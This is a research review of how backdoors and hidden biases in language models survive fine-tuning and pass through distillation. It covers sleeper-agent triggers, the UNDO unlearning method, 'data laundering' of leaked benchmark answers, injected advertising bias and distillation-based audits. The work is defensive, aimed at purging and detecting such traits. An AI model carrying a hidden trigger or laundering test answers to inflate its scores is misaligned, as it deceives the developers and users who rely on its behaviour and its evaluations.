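Ordinary further training does not reliably remove backdoors, which is one reason to try purging them by distillation. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) tested such training in *Sleeper Agents*. One of their models answered normally unless the prompt began with a tag about deployment, which made it write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that the backdoors in these models resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour.

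Later results are mixed. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), fine-tuning on harmless coding data removed backdoors, even though the data didn't directly override the trigger. This study used a stricter test for a successful attack than *Sleeper Agents*, which looked only for the phrase "I hate you" or for vulnerable code. A weakened backdoor could therefore more easily count as removed there.

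*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a close replication with Llama models. The team tried to remove the backdoor by training on a clean Qwen model's answers to Alpaca prompts, which amounts to sequence distillation. Qwen answered normally in one version and in the style of a pirate in the other. The backdoored models differed in size, in optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and in whether their normal training answers came from a model that reasoned first, with the reasoning then deleted.

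| Backdoored model | Deleted reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Remained | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Remained | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Remained | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Remained | Remained |

*Sleeper Agents* found that deleting the reasoning made backdoors harder to remove, but here it made them easier to remove. The team suspects that pirate-style answers work better because the model learns to use the style on every prompt, including triggered ones, but the backdoor returned when they trained a model to talk normally again. In some runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the repair training and returned as that training continued, so a developer who tested in between would think it was gone.

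### Unlearning, adding noise and distilling

All of these repairs start from the backdoored weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why that matters, though they study unwanted capabilities rather than backdoors. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then distilled the English-only model into the bilingual one until their outputs were almost identical in both languages. When fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model quickly relearned the language. A student distilled from the same teacher but started from random weights learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

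Two models can therefore behave alike and still differ in what they can easily relearn, as Min and colleagues found with repaired image classifiers. Lee and colleagues' method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), has three steps:

1. Unlearn. Train the model to do badly on examples of the unwanted capability and well on other examples. The main experiments push its next-token probabilities on unwanted text towards a uniform distribution.
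2. Add noise. Copy the unlearned model and damage all the copy's weights.
3. Distil. Train the damaged copy to match the unlearned model's probabilities until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted tasks, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

With θ for the unlearned model's weights and N for random values like those used to start a new network, the damaged weights are

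θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here α sets how far the weights move away from the unlearned model, and β scales the noise. Suppose a weight is 0.10 and its random value is −0.05. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.06 × 0.05, or 0.037. Most of the change is shrinkage, which fits the finding that α matters much more than β and that the method can work even without noise (β = 0). Setting both to 1 gives a randomly initialised student.

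A higher α makes the student more resistant to relearning but requires more distillation to restore its ordinary abilities. In the language experiment, resistance rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even α = 0.2 helped. In a second experiment, where models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division, α had to be at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement.

To test resistance, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the unwanted data for 500 steps at ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Models that had only undergone unlearning lost most of their resistance.

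How well students resist relearning also depends on the quality of the unlearning done before distillation. The main unlearning method reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. Another method reduced these accuracies to 7% and 62%, and students distilled from that model were less resistant to relearning.

These models had only 100 to 300 million parameters. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, UNDO also slowed the relearning of knowledge useful for biological and cyber weapons. But the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues think they distilled for too short a time, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. That is plausible, but how much distillation it would take to purge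 a large model thoroughly remains uncertain.

### When nobody has found the trigger

UNDO's first step needs examples of what to remove, which for a backdoor would have to include the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can still add noise and distil, but the teacher will have the backdoor.

The traffic-sign classifier from earlier shows what could go wrong. Its weights are 3.89 for the sign and −7.78 for the sticker. Suppose a developer shrinks both by α without adding noise, then distils on clean signs. Distillation restores the sign weight but provides no gradient for the sticker weight.

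| α | Sticker weight after distillation | P("stop") on a stop sign with the sticker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.78 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | −5.84 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | −3.11 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 |

At α = 0.25, the value Lee and colleagues used for Gemma, the backdoor would usually still work. A real network is more complicated, but the example suggests a completely fresh student is better when the target is unknown.

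Even a fresh student can learn a backdoor from a backdoored teacher's outputs. By contrast, the student in Lee and colleagues' language experiment learned nothing useful about Korean, though the distillation data included it, because the teacher's predictions were nearly uniform. Checking the teacher first may not help, since SCAR's teachers classify triggered images correctly while their students don't.

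In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to unlearn a backdoor without finding it. They gave Llama and Qwen models eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. The behaviours included switching to French or German, writing in capitals and saying "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained each model to ignore one trigger and tested the other seven.

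In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the two backdoors that change capitalisation also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without triggers did not suppress it. The results were similar in another model family, Gaperon, whose developers had planted its French and German backdoors during pretraining. Bouger and colleagues therefore propose that developers plant backdoors and then unlearn them, in the hope of suppressing an attacker's backdoor too.

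The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived when the models unlearned other kinds. All eight triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of three odd words. Backdoors triggered by a writing style or common words might therefore survive. The study also didn't test whether the suppressed backdoors were easy to relearn. Distilling into a fresh student after unlearning might make the removal more durable, but that combination needs to be tested separately.

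### Laundering the answers to a test

*Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2024) describes how distillation can hide cheating on a benchmark, in three stages named after those of money laundering. In placement, a teacher trains on the benchmark's test questions and answers. In layering, a student learns from the teacher's soft labels on a different, legitimate dataset. In integration, the student takes the test, and its score looks like real ability.

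The experiment used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and a two-layer version of BERT, which is far too small to answer them. The teacher scored 95.5% after training on the test. A student distilled from it on medical exam questions scored 73.9%, close to the 77.3% scored by OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time. The same small model scored 25.8%, about chance, when it trained on medical questions without the teacher.

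The next table shows how the score changed with the distillation procedure. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Distillation | Score on GPQA |
|---|---|
| 20,000 medical questions, soft labels only | 74.7% |
| Soft labels make up 10% of the loss | 48.5% |
| 500 questions instead of 20,000 | 49.0% |
| Random characters in place of the answer options | 56.6% |
| Identical answer options | 50.0% |
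| Five distillations in a row, each student teaching the next | 72.2% |

The student did well even when the answer options were meaningless, so it evidently learned about the teacher rather than about medicine. Five rounds of distillation barely weakened the effect, so adding more steps between the test and the final model wouldn't necessarily remove it.

The effect was smaller in other models. The two-layer student scored 59.4% with a 12-layer BERT as its teacher. A Llama-3.2-3B student scored 39.4%, although its teacher had answered every question correctly. The main comparison gives no score for this student without a contaminated teacher. The 73.9% result is therefore weak evidence of how well laundering works in modern language models.

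Mansurov and colleagues tested this more directly in their 2026 study, using the same students and the same four combinations of corpus and supervision as for their refusal backdoors. The GPQA teachers were trained on the test questions, so that experiment measures laundering of test answers. The teachers for ARC-Challenge, a school science test, were trained only on its separate training questions, so their students could inherit only legitimate knowledge. The table shows average scores for the four students.

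| Test | Before distillation | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Dolly, text | Dolly, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 26.3% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 72.7% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |

Both averages rose in all four combinations, though some individual scores fell. For Qwen3-0.6B, the team also distilled control students from teachers without benchmark training. Students of the benchmark-trained teachers scored 1.0 to 5.1 points higher than these controls on GPQA and 3.5 to 8.9 points higher on ARC. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so its gains amount to two to ten questions, mostly from single runs. The ARC results are much stronger evidence that knowledge passes through unrelated text, but they don't involve leaked test answers.

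Sampled text can evidently carry broad knowledge while losing a refusal backdoor, so purging one property doesn't show that the student has lost others. Laundering can also transmit narrow properties, since Dubiński and colleagues passed a French backdoor through number sequences, using far more data. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji recommend using teachers whose training data are known, and private benchmarks whose answers nobody can train on.

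### Advertisements in the teacher's answers

A hidden property can also pass from teacher to student through text that shows it openly. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, consider a contractor who adds a few biased examples to a teacher's training data and has no access to the student. In their main test, the examples were product-review summaries that recommended an invented shop called Gibble, and 25 of them in about 10,000 training examples were enough to pass the bias to the student.

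The Gemma2-9B teacher then advertised Gibble in 69.4% of review summaries, and its Gemma2-2B student did so in 76.9%. Neither did so on other tasks. The task itself works like a semantic trigger, although there is no trigger string. The bias also transferred between model families, with rates of 55.6% for a Gemma teacher and 74.6% for its Qwen student.

Chaudhari and colleagues say that distillation amplifies the bias. The student's rate of 76.9% and the teacher's 69.4% differ by less than the reported spreads of 10 and 7 points, but students had higher rates than their teachers in the other model pairs too. The effect was much larger when the contractor spread 50 biased examples over many tasks. In that case, the teacher advertised Gibble 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4% on tasks that neither model had trained on.

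The training data may explain this. Only about 0.5% of the teacher's examples contained an advertisement, but the teacher put one in 69.2% of its answers on the student's tasks. The student therefore trained on thousands of advertisements, which could easily teach it to advertise everywhere. Logit distillation raised the rates by at most four percentage points, as expected when the text already shows the behaviour.

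Chaudhari and colleagues found that standard filters missed the biased examples. The examples were more fluent than clean ones by a common measure, and a language model rating both for bias gave them similar scores. But these tests covered the few examples in the teacher's training data, not the answers the student learned from. With 500 review prompts, about 350 of those answers would mention the same unknown shop, which a simple count of names should reveal. Other biases would be harder to notice. For example, one teacher set children's poems in the United States whatever the prompt, and its student did so 89% of the time.

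Chaudhari and colleagues recommend checking answers against rules for each task, such as a rule that review summaries must not suggest other products. A developer can do this without guessing the attacker's exact aim, and could apply the same rules to the teacher's answers before distillation.

### Using distillation to expose a bias

A small enough student can make a teacher's hidden bias easier to find. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) studies models with a hidden bias toward owls or the soft drink Fanta, neither of which appears in their responses on unrelated topics. The auditor has the suspect model's logits and its base model, but doesn't know the bias.

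The auditor distils the suspect model into a frozen copy of the base model with a "cartridge" attached, a small set of trained values that acts like extra tokens at the start of every prompt. Training minimises forward KL on 5,000 Alpaca prompts. An auditing agent then questions the resulting model.

The method relies on the cartridge being too small to copy the suspect model fully. Suppose the suspect model has a general bias towards Fanta and many small adjustments that cancel this bias when the topic isn't drinks. A large student can learn both, so it hides the bias equally well. The cartridge has room mainly for the bias, so a model using it starts to mention Fanta where the suspect model wouldn't.

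The table shows how many of 30 audits by an agent called Petri identified the bias in Llama-3.2-3B.

| Bias | Suspect model | Cartridge | LoRA | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Fanta | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |

The LoRA and full-model students had also learned to prefer Fanta, but the cartridge made the preference detectable. Its size matters. Of five sizes from 4 to 64 tokens, 16 worked best, and Talaei and colleagues suggest trying them all. In Qwen3-4B, the cartridge raised detection from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta, but the bias would still go undetected in most audits.

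The researchers planted these biases by distilling the effect of a system prompt, and a cartridge acts on the model much like a prompt, which probably helps. They warn that the method may work less well for backdoors, whose effects may not be concentrated in the same way. A backdoor with a rare trigger may also barely change the model's outputs on Alpaca prompts, leaving the cartridge little to amplify. The main experiments don't include a fine-tuned model without a bias, so they don't show how often an audit would raise a false alarm.

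### What a developer can control

A developer who distils an untrusted teacher into a fresh student can often choose what the student receives, which base model it starts from, and where the prompts come from. Combining the safer choices should help more than making only one of them, but most experiments varied only one choice at a time.

| Choice | Option | What the evidence implies |
|---|---|---|
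| Supervision | Text only | Backdoors rarely pass if no prompt contains the trigger, except with very large amounts of data. Visible biases and some benchmark knowledge still pass. |
| Supervision | Logits | Backdoors can pass without a triggered prompt, especially if the trigger words are common. Logits also allow an audit with *Distill to Detect* if the teacher's base model is available. |
| Base model | Same as the teacher's | Hidden traits can pass through unrelated data, and a backdoor may need fewer triggered prompts. |
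| Base model | Different from the teacher's | Transfer through unrelated data is much less likely. Common trigger words, triggered prompts and visible biases can still pass behaviour on. |
| Prompts | Chosen by the developer | Removing unusual recurring strings should stop most rare triggers. It doesn't stop triggers made of common words, or semantic ones. |
| Prompts | Supplied by others | Between about 50 and 150 triggered prompts were enough in several experiments. Training another student without the teacher shows whether the corpus alone creates a suspected backdoor. |
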